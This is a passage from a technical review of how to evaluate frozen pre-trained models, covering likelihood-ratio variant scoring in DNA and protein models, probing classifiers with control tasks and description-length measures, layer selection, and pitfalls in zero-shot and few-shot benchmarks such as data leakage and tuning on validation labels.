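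On three of the four tasks tested, little of the benefit remained after full fine-tuning. For splice sites, the new training raised DNABERT-2's AUROC from 0.653 to 0.705 with a linear probe, but only from 0.9738 to 0.9744 with fine-tuning. On the fourth task, which concerns variants that affect gene expression, the fine-tuned score still rose from 0.667 to 0.724.

### Likelihood ratios

A model's own probabilities offer a readout that is closer to its pre-training. The score of a variant is

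log P(variant) − log P(reference) = log [P(variant) / P(reference)],

and a strongly negative score suggests harm. The reasoning is evolutionary. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so they are rare in the sequences on which developers train these models, and a good model should find them improbable. *The DNA dialect*, a review of DNA models, describes this ratio as a common zero-shot score for variants.

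With a masked model, the evaluator hides the mutated position and reads the model's probabilities for the original and mutated residues. If a protein model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.40 and the mutated one 0.01, the score is ln(0.01/0.40), or about −3.7. For a variant with several mutations, *ProtLingo* (2026) adds up these scores across the mutated sites.

A left-to-right model has to score the original and mutated sequences in full, because a mutation also changes the probability of every token after it. *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families* does this with Evo 2, scoring 8,000 bases around each variant on both strands of the DNA and averaging the two results. When a mutation deletes bases, the window extends into the neighbouring DNA to keep its length the same. Otherwise the shorter sequence would have an advantage,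 since every additional token lowers the total probability.

The choice of scoring method also depends on how a model divides sequences into tokens. Patel and colleagues scored variants by cosine distance for all their DNA models, but by likelihood only for those with fixed-length tokens. Models such as DNABERT-2 use byte-pair encoding, which merges common strings of bases into tokens of different lengths. Changing one base can then change how the whole sequence is divided, which makes the probabilities of the original and changed sequences hard to compare.

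Likelihood scoring has been much more successful for proteins than cosine distance has been for non-coding DNA. Marin and colleagues left protein-coding variants out of BEND because models of the protein sequence could already predict their effects with high accuracy. They also point out that proteins are short and dense with information, while the signals in a genome are sparse and may be thousands of bases apart. The standard test for proteins is ProteinGym, a collection of over 200 laboratory experiments that each measured how well many mutants of a protein worked. Its main score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the mutants and the measured ranking. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) introduces PoET-2, which reached the best zero-shot results to date on some of the harder mutations and on clinical variants.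 PoET-2 has more information than a plain sequence model because its prompt contains natural relatives of the protein, and its final score is an average over several such prompts.

Likelihoods from a DNA model can also help distinguish harmful from harmless variants in protein-coding genes. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Evo 2 did this for one gene, ACVRL1, with an AUROC of 0.797. Only 13 of the 309 variants were harmless, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.656 to 0.921. On 39 variants that several tools had all scored, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor for changes of a single amino acid. *Computational Characterization of Pathogenic LMNA Missense Variants* cites earlier tests in which Evo 2 was competitive with specialised tools on single-base changes in coding DNA and better than them on other coding variants, such as insertions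 and deletions.

A likelihood ratio is likely to work only where the model has learned what a normal sequence looks like. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) tests 12 DNA models on mutations in five sets of DNA constructs. Nearly all the models did much worse when the unmutated sequence had a low likelihood. A low likelihood for the unmutated sequence is therefore a reason to distrust the variant's score, and evaluators can check for it without labels. Newer pre-training data does not reliably improve performance. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compares versions of the protein model AMPLIFY trained on successive yearly databases, and their ProteinGym correlations fluctuated instead of rising steadily.

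### Prompts and label descriptions

With text, the evaluator can describe each class in words. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 datasets this way. For Amazon reviews, one description states that the overall sentiment is positive and the other that it is negative. An embedding model encodes the text and the descriptions separately, and the predicted class is the one whose description has the highest cosine similarity to the text. An entailment model reads the text together with one description and estimates whether the text implies it. A reranker, which is built to sort search results, scores how relevant each description is to the text. A chat model gets a multiple-choice question, and its answer is the option with the highest next-token probability.

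The table shows some of the results. The score is F1 averaged first over classes and then over datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Readout | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, pre-trained only | Cosine similarity | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on entailment | Entailment score | 0.59–0.60 |
| GTE-large, trained to match texts | Cosine similarity | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Cosine similarity | 0.59 |
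| Qwen3-8B | Multiple-choice prompt | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Relevance score | 0.72 |

The three plain encoders, BERT, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, scored between 0.27 and 0.30. On the sentiment datasets, most of which have two classes, they scored 0.34 to 0.38. Always choosing the same label on a balanced two-class dataset would score 0.33, so these models probably did that most of the time. Pre-training did not teach them to place a review near a sentence about its sentiment. GTE-large used the same cosine readout and scored more than twice as high, which suggests that training for matching makes a large difference. Entailment training also more than doubled DeBERTa's score, but the readout changed along with the weights, so the two effects are hard to separate. The three Qwen3 models are about the same size, but they too differ in both training and readout.

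A cleaner comparison keeps the weights fixed and changes only the readout. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating RECABILITIES of Foundation Models*, did this for recommendation, where the model must predict whether a user will like an item. In the prompt version, the model reads the user's past choices and the new item, then a question such as whether the user will be interested. If l_yes and l_no are the raw scores it gives to the two answers, the prediction is

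e^(l_yes) / (e^(l_yes) + e^(l_no)).

In the embedding version, the model embeds the user's history and the item separately, and the prediction is their cosine similarity.

On fashion purchases from H&M, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an AUC of 0.717 with the prompt and 0.605 with embeddings. OPT, with about 1 billion parameters, had 0.565 and 0.637. Mistral therefore did far better than OPT with the prompt but worse with embeddings. Their order reversed in this way on three of the five datasets for which Liu and colleagues list both scores. Smaller models tended to do better with embeddings than with the prompt, perhaps because they are poor at following a written question. Both methods can also give low scores to a model that could learn the task. BERT scored about 0.52 on H&M with either method, but 0.87 with the prompt after fine-tuning.

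The choice of tasks can also change the ranking. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) trained language models of 100 million and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words. The larger models were generally ahead after fine-tuning on a set of language tasks, but the smaller ones were among the best in the zero-shot tests, which used the probabilities of words and sentences. Almost all of this reversal came from tests of how well the models' probabilities help explain people's reading times and brain activity. The two sizes differed little on the zero-shot tasks scored by accuracy. An average over all the zero-shot tasks would therefore favour the smaller models mainly because they are better at predicting how people read, which few users need.

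### How zero-shot tests go wrong

The model may have seen the test data in pre-training, and it matters whether it saw only the inputs or also the answers. *NABench* accepts that some of its sequences may be in the models' training data, but argues that the measured fitness values are not. This is a fair argument against memorised answers, but the models may still handle familiar sequences more easily. The risk is greater for text because many classification datasets are online with their labels. Aarab avoided models whose developers list the test datasets as supervised training data, but could not rule out undocumented overlap. *ViroGym* (2026), a benchmark for viral proteins, tests models trained on data from before 2021 against measurements that laboratories mostly collected later.

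One sign of this problem is a drop in scores on data newer than the model. Another is unusually high scores on data from a single source. In the recommendation tests, a model called P5 did well on two Amazon datasets and less well on most others. Liu and colleagues think this is because its developers had trained it on a third Amazon dataset.

A looser use of "zero-shot" can hide the fact that a model was trained for the task. *MutAtlas* (2026) fine-tunes the protein model ESM-2 on mutation preferences derived from other models and physics-based calculations, then reports the fine-tuned model's ProteinGym score as zero-shot. The training used no ProteinGym measurements. The result may well be useful to biologists, but it doesn't show what ESM-2 had learned from pre-training alone.

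Choosing the readout based on test results is harder to spot. Suppose a model has 24 layers, the evaluator tries three kinds of pooling on each, and none of the 72 combinations contains any information about the labels. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless variants, chance alone gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. If the combinations were independent, the best of them would score about 0.60 on average. With 1,000 variants of each kind, it would score about 0.53. Real layers resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it can easily exceed the differences between models. The usual sign is a paper that reports only the best setting for each model without saying which data the evaluator used to find it. The evaluator can instead choose the readout using a small labelled set from a different task.

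Baselines can also have an advantage over the model if they are trained on labels. DeepSEA, a specialised DNA model, scored 0.70 on BEND's expression variants with a supervised method, but about 0.60 with an unsupervised one. The best pre-trained model also scored 0.60. Feng and colleagues trained a convolutional network separately on each of their datasets, and it beat the frozen embeddings on most multi-species tasks. They expected this, since the network could adjust all its weights to each dataset. A user without labels could not train this network, and needs a label-free baseline such as principal components of the raw data. That baseline can fairly be fitted to the user's unlabelled data, because the user could do the same in practice.

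## Training a small classifier on frozen embeddings

An evaluator who has labels can train a probe to extract the information in an embedding, instead of guessing which distance or clustering rule will reveal it. But some of the score may then be due to the probe rather than the embedding.

### The procedure

A basic probing test has five steps.

1. Divide the labelled data into training, validation and test sets, and keep closely related items in the same set.
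2. Freeze the model, run every sequence through it once and save the vectors from each layer of interest.
3. Pool the vectors and standardise each coordinate, using means and standard deviations from the training set only.
4. Fit a regularised classifier on the training set for each combination of layer, pooling method and penalty strength, and keep the combination that scores best on the validation set.
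5. Score that combination on the test set, once.

Logistic regression is the usual first choice of classifier. With two classes, written as y = 1 and y = −1, it finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·eᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where eᵢ is the embedding of example i and N is the number of training examples. If w·e + b is 2 for some example, the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the example belongs to class 1 and 2.13 if it doesn't. With more than two classes, each class gets its own row of weights, as in BERT's task head.

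The last term penalises large weights. Embeddings often have 768 coordinates or more, and with fewer examples than coordinates, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of the training set, even a random one. The penalty makes this harder. It also makes standardising important. In the four-group example, the coordinate for the label was a tenth as large as the coordinate for the batch, so it would need ten times the weight to have the same effect, and the penalty on that weight would be a hundred times as large.

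Datta and colleagues followed this procedure with five families of DNA models, six pooling methods and two classifiers. The probes reached 95% to 100% of a fine-tuned model's score on promoters, but only 60% to 88% on splice sites, where the exact position of a few bases matters. On a task that combines both kinds of splice site, for example, HyenaDNA's probe had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.96 after fine-tuning. These percentages are rough because many of the fine-tuned scores came from other publications with different set-ups. For mutations, the probe's input was the original embedding u, the mutated embedding v, their difference v − u and the absolute value of that difference. Unlike a cosine distance, a probe trained on this input can learn which directions of change are harmful.

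Extracting the embeddings can be difficult. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark that had to exclude 13 of the 53 genomic models it surveyed, recommends that developers document how to extract them.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Suppose a probe identifies the part of speech of 97% of words correctly. The embeddings may represent parts of speech in some simple way, or they may only identify each word, and the probe has memorised from its training labels that "dog" is a noun. A large enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from an embedding that preserves the input.

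Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn from the real frequencies of the 45 tags, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be an adverb. Nothing in the language supports these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

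selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows some of their results on the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

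The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate, but the network can also learn nearly all the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help here. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units helped, with almost no loss of accuracy.

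Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher because words are easier to identify from its vectors, not because it represents parts of speech better.

The random-label control works only if items recur. Most DNA sequences in a benchmark occur only once, so if each one gets its own random label, a probe can't learn anything from the training labels that helps it predict the test labels. Any probe would score at chance on the control, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. An evaluator would have to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as a gene family.

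### The case against selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H_q(T | R) is the average log loss of probe q. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the best probe available, however complex. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since learning words is part of learning a language.

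"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces the control task with a control function c, which removes the context from the representation and leaves only the word. The gain from context is H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R), where H is entropy, T is the linguistic label and R is the representation. The paper compares multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, in eleven languages. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five. It did better on grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

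In Turkish, the estimated information about parts of speech was 0.13 bits lower for BERT's vectors than for the fixed vectors. BERT's vectors cannot actually contain less, because they determine the word and therefore its fixed vector. The probe had failed to extract all the information with the labels it had. Pimentel and colleagues also prove, under a mild assumption, that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence itself. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

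The argument for very large probes is right about mutual information, but someone choosing an embedding mostly cares how easily a classifier can extract that information. A very large probe measures this poorly because it can hide differences between embeddings. Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, which limits the predictors in advance, is closer to what that person needs.

Another objection is that selectivity depends partly on how easily the probe can identify words from the embedding. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the pre-trained one. If only the probe's capacity mattered, accuracy would have stayed the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, which is too strong.

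The choice between the two controls may matter less than the choice of score. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and gain have very similar errors if both use log loss. In their original forms, selectivity uses accuracy and gain uses log loss, and their rankings of probes had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16. But rankings from the accuracy and log-loss versions of the same criterion were about as weakly correlated.

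### Counting the effort: description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to get one.

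In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ Σᵢ log₂ pⱼ(yᵢ | eᵢ)

Here pⱼ is the probe trained on the first tⱼ examples, and i runs over the next block, from tⱼ + 1 to tⱼ₊₁.

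Suppose the labels for 800 two-class examples are sent in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits. With one embedding, the successive probes give every correct label a probability of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so the remaining blocks take about 32, 30 and 30 bits, for a total of 192. With a second embedding, the probability stays at 0.5 until the probe has been trained on 400 labels and then rises to 0.95, for a total of 430 bits. Both embeddings lead to equally good final predictions, but the second needs many more labels to reach them.

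The variational code includes the cost of the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a distribution β. The length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | eᵢ)]

where KL measures how far β has moved from the prior. A simple rule needs little movement and is cheap to send. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which it also gave much tighter estimates, though Voita and Titov found that the two codes mostly agreed.

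"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" tested two codes, variational and online, that measure how many bits are needed to transmit the labels given the embeddings. It compared real part-of-speech tags with Hewitt and Liang's random tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code needed only 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy ranked the two sets of tags in the wrong order in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers also changed with the random seed, but the description length ranking did not.

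Whitney and colleagues object that description length depends on the size of the dataset. With 461 labelled words, ELMo's lowest layer had the shortest code of its three layers. With 474,838 words, its code was the longest, and the first contextual layer had the shortest. If the labels are partly unpredictable, the length also keeps growing with every example, however good the probe is. They propose counting only the loss above a chosen target ε:

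surplus = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss after i examples. This total stops growing once the probe reaches the target. If it never does, the evaluator can report only a lower bound. They suggest setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw input. Any of these measures needs a target or a dataset size that resembles the intended use, and on small datasets the evaluator should average over several orderings of the examples.

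### DNA models on regulatory tasks

The largest practical dispute about probing in genomics concerns regulatory DNA, which controls when and in which cells genes are active. In *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings from four frozen models with one-hot input, which represents each base as a single 1 and three 0s. The models were the Nucleotide Transformer, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and GPN, a convolutional model that the team had trained on the human genome.

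Their main head was a convolutional network that took the vectors of all the tokens as input. For comparison, they gave one-hot sequences to a nearly identical network. They also tested supervised models, including Sei, which was trained on 21,907 datasets measuring proteins on DNA and related features. The table summarises the six tasks.

| Task | Frozen DNA models against one-hot input | Supervised alternatives |
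|---|---|---|
| Enhancer activity of 230-base sequences in two cell lines | Worse, except GPN | A residual network trained from scratch did best |
| Binding of ten proteins to DNA | Slightly worse; GPN sometimes better | Sei did well, but had seen such data in training |
| Effects of single mutations on enhancer activity | GPN slightly better, Nucleotide Transformer worse | Sei's embeddings did best |
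| Splicing of RNA in 56 tissues | Mostly worse | A network trained on RNA-binding proteins beat all but GPN |
| How well RNA polymerase keeps transcribing a sequence | Worse, except GPN | The RNA-binding network did best |
| Binding of ten proteins to RNA | Slightly worse on average | Sei's embeddings did much worse |

Tang and colleagues first tested the DNA models on the mutations without labels, and no correlation with the measured effects exceeded 0.14. They then trained the convolutional network on the enhancer data and used it to predict the effects of the same mutations. In the two cell lines, its correlations were 0.19 and 0.20 with the Nucleotide Transformer's embeddings, 0.33 and 0.44 with GPN's, 0.32 and 0.37 with one-hot input, and 0.58 and 0.70 with Sei's. Sei's poor results on RNA suggest that supervised pre-training helps mainly when its tasks resemble the new one.

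The problem of the strong probe recurs with the convolutional head, because it can learn short DNA patterns by itself, from one-hot input or from any embedding that preserves the sequence. In the protein-binding task, a small network given only the Nucleotide Transformer's summary token did much worse than the convolutional one. Except on the protein CTCF, it scored about as well as the same kind of network given only the frequencies of the 16 two-letter strings. This suggests that the summary token contains little more information about binding than these frequencies do, and that the convolutional network's better performance came mostly from patterns it learned itself.

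Earlier papers had reported better results for DNA models after fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues agree that fine-tuning helps, and on the enhancer task it brought the DNA models level with the residual network. But they argue that the earlier benchmarks used relatively simple tasks and did not compare against the best available baselines, and that fine-tuning makes it hard to tell what pre-training contributed. They conclude that the models learn most cell-type-specific features during fine-tuning, and that pre-training may mostly provide a starting point with low-level sequence statistics.

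The first part of this criticism is well supported, but the conclusion about where the features come from is more speculative. Fine-tuning copies of the models with random weights would test it more directly. *Tokenization to Transfer* found such copies to be surprisingly strong baselines in genomics. Tang and colleagues also split several datasets at random, so similar sequences in the training and test sets could have helped a network trained on raw sequences. However, they split the splicing data by chromosome and got much the same result.

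Results for newer models are mixed. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, counts of six-letter strings beat the embeddings of the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 52 of 57 datasets, but beat those of NTv3, the latest Nucleotide Transformer tested, on only 13. NTv3 outperformed the counts on average with a random forest, a neural network and logistic regression, and its lead was largest with logistic regression (0.096 in MCC). A larger lead with a simpler probe is good evidence that the embedding makes the information easier to use. On a different task, Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that a probe on Evo 2 embeddings separated disease-causing variants from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants. Tang and colleagues asked about activity in particular types of cell, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

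### The same embeddings, different scores

The way the evaluator trains the probe can change the ranking of models, even when the embeddings are fixed. *Same Model, Better Performance* (Greco and Rawlik, 2025) reports this problem in BEND. To save computation, BEND stores the embeddings on disk and reads them back while training the probe. For most tasks, it stores them in genomic order and shuffles them only within a small buffer in memory.

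For DNA methylation, the buffer held 200 of the 959,039 training examples. About 37% of neighbouring sequences in this dataset overlap, typically by 90% of their length, so a training batch could consist largely of near-duplicates. The order also depended on the number of processes reading the data, and people tend to set both this number and the buffer size according to their hardware.

With HyenaDNA's embeddings, the AUROC was 0.868 with one reading process and 0.878 with fifteen. When Greco and Rawlik shuffled the sequences before storing the embeddings, the AUROCs rose to 0.900 and 0.901, respectively. On gene finding, removing the buffer reduced the MCC from 0.115 to 0.076 without shuffled storage, but only from 0.112 to 0.108 with it.

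| Methylation, AUROC | HyenaDNA | DNABERT-2 | ResNet-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEND's default | 0.868 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| Shuffled before storage | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.919 |

ResNet-LM, a baseline from BEND, moved from second place to first. The original gap of 0.003 was too small to mean much, but the gains from proper shuffling were also uneven, from 0.017 for DNABERT-2 to 0.032 for HyenaDNA. Published differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on this task are therefore hard to trust unless the evaluators shuffled the data properly. Shuffling takes almost no effort, and it matters even more for the online code, whose first probes use only the beginning of the dataset.

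### Which layer to probe

In 2026, Cho, Kim and Kim, in *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, examined the usual choice of the last layer with 8,008 single-base variants from ClinVar, a database of variants and their links to disease. They used the second version of the Nucleotide Transformer and the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. For each layer they computed one number, the length of the change in the vector at the mutated position:

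s = ‖h(variant) − h(reference)‖

In both the Nucleotide Transformer and Evo 2, the layer whose number best separated the variants by itself was in the middle of the network. A classifier trained on the numbers from all layers together relied most on a different layer. When layers were removed one at a time, the classifier suffered most from losing a fairly early layer in the Nucleotide Transformer and a late layer in Evo 2.

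Suppose layers 12 and 13 contain nearly the same strong signal and layer 3 contains a weaker signal of its own. Layer 12 may have the best score when each layer is probed alone, but removing it from a combined probe lowers the score only slightly because layer 13 can replace it. Removing layer 3 loses a signal that no other layer provides. A layer's single score is therefore a good guide for a probe that uses one layer, but it doesn't reliably show which layers a combined probe can do without.

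In the Nucleotide Transformer, the single number from a middle layer had an AUROC 0.049 higher than the usual 1,024-number average of the last layer. Picking the best of a few dozen layers on the same variants could explain perhaps 0.01 of that difference. In Evo 2, the last-layer average was competitive with the numbers from all layers combined. Cho and colleagues conclude that using the last layer by default wastes information specifically in masked models. This is still a guess, because it rests on one masked model and one left-to-right model, which also differ in size and architecture.

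The best layer also changes with the task. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* compares the layers of two gene-expression models. For ordering cells along a developmental path, the best layer was 60% through the network and did 31% better than the last layer. For predicting how T cells respond to a perturbation, the best layer ranged from the first to almost the last, depending on how active the cells were. An evaluator should therefore repeat the layer search for each task and run the same search for every model in a comparison.

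If there are too few labels for this, it is still possible to rule out some layers by examining the vectors themselves. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes taking the deepest layer where the values are moderate in size, the vectors still point in varied directions and the behaviour is stable across random seeds. In Evo-1, this was layer 10 of 32. Large values are a problem partly because these models often run in a 16-bit format with only seven bits for the fraction, so rounding errors grow with the size of the values and can distort the angles between vectors.

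## Testing with a handful of labelled examples

A biologist who can label only twenty sequences learns little from the score of a probe trained on 20,000. A few-shot test allows only as many labels as such a user would have. Evaluators usually state the number in shots, where a k-shot test supplies k labelled examples of each class. With so few examples, the score depends heavily on which ones are drawn and how the evaluator turns them into a classifier.

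### Three procedures

The simplest procedure averages the embeddings of each class's examples,

μ_c = (x₁ + … + x_k) / k,

and gives a new input the class whose average is nearest, by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. It has almost nothing to tune, but it also can't change how much each coordinate counts.

A regularised classifier, usually the logistic regression of the previous section, can learn this from the same examples.

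With a language model, the evaluator can instead leave the weights fixed and write the examples and their answers into the prompt before the new question, as in the GPT-3 tests. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, point out that the score then also depends on the order of the examples and the wording of the prompt, where even a comma can matter.

Averaging and logistic regression are closely related. With two classes and one example of each, logistic regression puts its boundary halfway between the examples, however strong the penalty on the weights, and so does assigning inputs to the nearest average by Euclidean distance. With more examples, logistic regression with a very strong penalty still gives nearly the same result as averaging if the classes are of equal size. With a very weak penalty, it gives the boundary with the widest gap to the examples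 on either side, if a straight boundary can separate them.

This can make a large difference. In the four-group example, the embedding had a large coordinate for the laboratory and a small one for the label. The table shows the average accuracy over random draws.

| Labelled examples per class | Nearest class average | Logistic regression, very weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 69% | 94% |
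| 10 | 59% | Almost 100% |

Averaging gets worse with more examples because the two classes rarely contain the same mix of laboratories. With ten examples per class, one extra example from a laboratory moves the average by 2, which equals the distance between the labels, and the classifier starts to sort by laboratory. Logistic regression fails only when each class comes entirely from a different laboratory, which soon becomes very unlikely as the number of examples grows.

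Real embeddings are seldom this lopsided, but the choice of procedure still affects the scores. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies image models that can also embed text. Many few-shot methods for these models blend the average embedding of a class's images with the embedding of its written description. Across ten datasets and five models, two linear probes trained on the same images beat this blend by 1.9 and 1.5 points on average, even when the blend used the best possible ratio for the test set.

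Putting labelled examples in a prompt is a different test from training a classifier on embeddings. A language model may be able to use the meanings of the class names to answer correctly without any examples, whereas the classifier can learn the classes only from its examples. For a prompted model, the gain over the same prompt without examples is therefore more informative than the few-shot score alone. A good score with one few-shot procedure is weak evidence about how the model would score with another, so a claim about few-shot ability should name the procedure.

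### The luck of the draw

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned an image model, DINOv2-small, on one satellite image per class. Its accuracy varied with the choice of images, with a 95% interval from below 50% to above 80%. In their main benchmark, which allows up to ten examples per class, the average accuracies of ten pre-trained models on the same satellite dataset ranged only from 84.1% to 89.1%. Someone who compared two of these models using one set of labelled images each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

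Accuracy also varies with the choice of example in a prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports one-shot accuracy from 53.1% to 71.2% across five draws of the example on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos. The first draw gave a gain of 16.1 points over a prompt with no example, but the average gain was 5.9. The standard deviation across draws was 6.8 points, which gives a 95% interval for the average gain of about −2.6 to 14.3, so adding an example may not help on average.

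Some of the variation may have nothing to do with the examples. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes a benchmark run with six sets of labelled examples, in which 25.7% of the answers changed at least once. Rerunning one unchanged prompt on four of the models showed that most of the OpenAI models' instability was noise between runs, while the examples made a real difference for the more stable models. Repeating the test several times with the same set of examples takes little compute and helps distinguish the two effects.

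The number of draws needed depends on how much accuracy varies between them. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across draws, five draws give a 95% interval of about ±12 points, and 100 draws give ±2. Giving every model the same draws makes comparisons much more precise, because an unlucky set of examples tends to lower every model's accuracy. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of only 3 points, five shared draws give an interval of ±3.7 points for that difference. Luo and colleagues use the same 600 draws per dataset for every model, and most of their intervals are about ±1 point.

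Even these intervals can be too narrow. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual method lets the same examples appear in many draws, so the interval reflects the randomness of the draws but not that of the dataset. With 500 labelled sequences, an evaluator can make 10,000 draws and get a tiny interval, but it doesn't account for how the result would vary with a different 500 sequences. Drawing sets that do not overlap fixes this, though the size of the dataset limits how many sets are possible. An evaluator who reuses examples can at least state what the interval covers.

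Rankings should also be reported with intervals. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) describes a procedure for text-embedding models that resamples the tasks and prompts 1,000 times, recomputes the ranking each time, and reports the range containing the middle 90% of each model's ranks. An evaluator can do the same with draws of labelled examples in place of prompts.

### Tuning on labels the user would not have

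Many evaluators train on a few examples but choose the prompt or training settings that score best on a large labelled validation set. Perez and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is not few-shot learning, since a user with that many labels could train on them. In what they call true few-shot learning, evaluators must use the same few examples for both training and tuning.

One study gave nine language models five examples each on a test of factual knowledge, with about twelve candidate prompts per type of fact. It chose a prompt either by cross-validation, which holds out each example in turn and predicts it from the other four, or by description length. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt on held-out data, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best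 prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. The study also tested smaller models with up to 40 examples, but the extra examples did not clearly help.

The problem also affected fine-tuning. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, averaged 77.2 on eight language tasks when Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings with validation labels. With cross-validation on the 32 training examples it averaged 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 for a random choice of settings. An older method, PET, had a published score of 74.1, so much of the apparent progress could have come from the validation labels. (PET's developers may have used such labels too, which would make its score flattering as well.)

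Perez and colleagues recommend counting every label that influenced a decision. If an evaluator trains on 16 examples of each of two classes and tunes on another 500, the fair comparison is a classifier trained on all 532. The rule also applies to zero-shot tests. They note that the developers of CLIP, an image-text model, tuned its prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers put the gain from tuning prompts at 5 points.

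The practice has continued. Li and colleagues note that Tip-Adapter, which many later few-shot methods for image-text models build on, searched for its settings on the test set. Luo and colleagues call the general problem the "validation set illusion" and show that good defaults don't solve it, because the best settings vary from task to task. Across ten one-shot tasks drawn from the same satellite dataset, the best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate for the pre-trained weights varied 25-fold. Cross-validation is impossible with one example per class, because holding it out leaves nothing to train on. With five examples per class, holding one out leaves four, so cross-validation finds the best settings for a four-shot task rather than a five-shot one.

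They train the classifier with every setting in a small grid and add up the scores it gives each class, so they don't have to choose one setting. On the satellite images, nine single settings had accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, averaging 60.0%, while combining learning rates gave 70.2%. A method that works only in a narrow range of settings gets a lower score, which seems fair, since a user without validation data would probably miss that range. The centre of the grid still comes from a different labelled dataset, and training takes several times as long.

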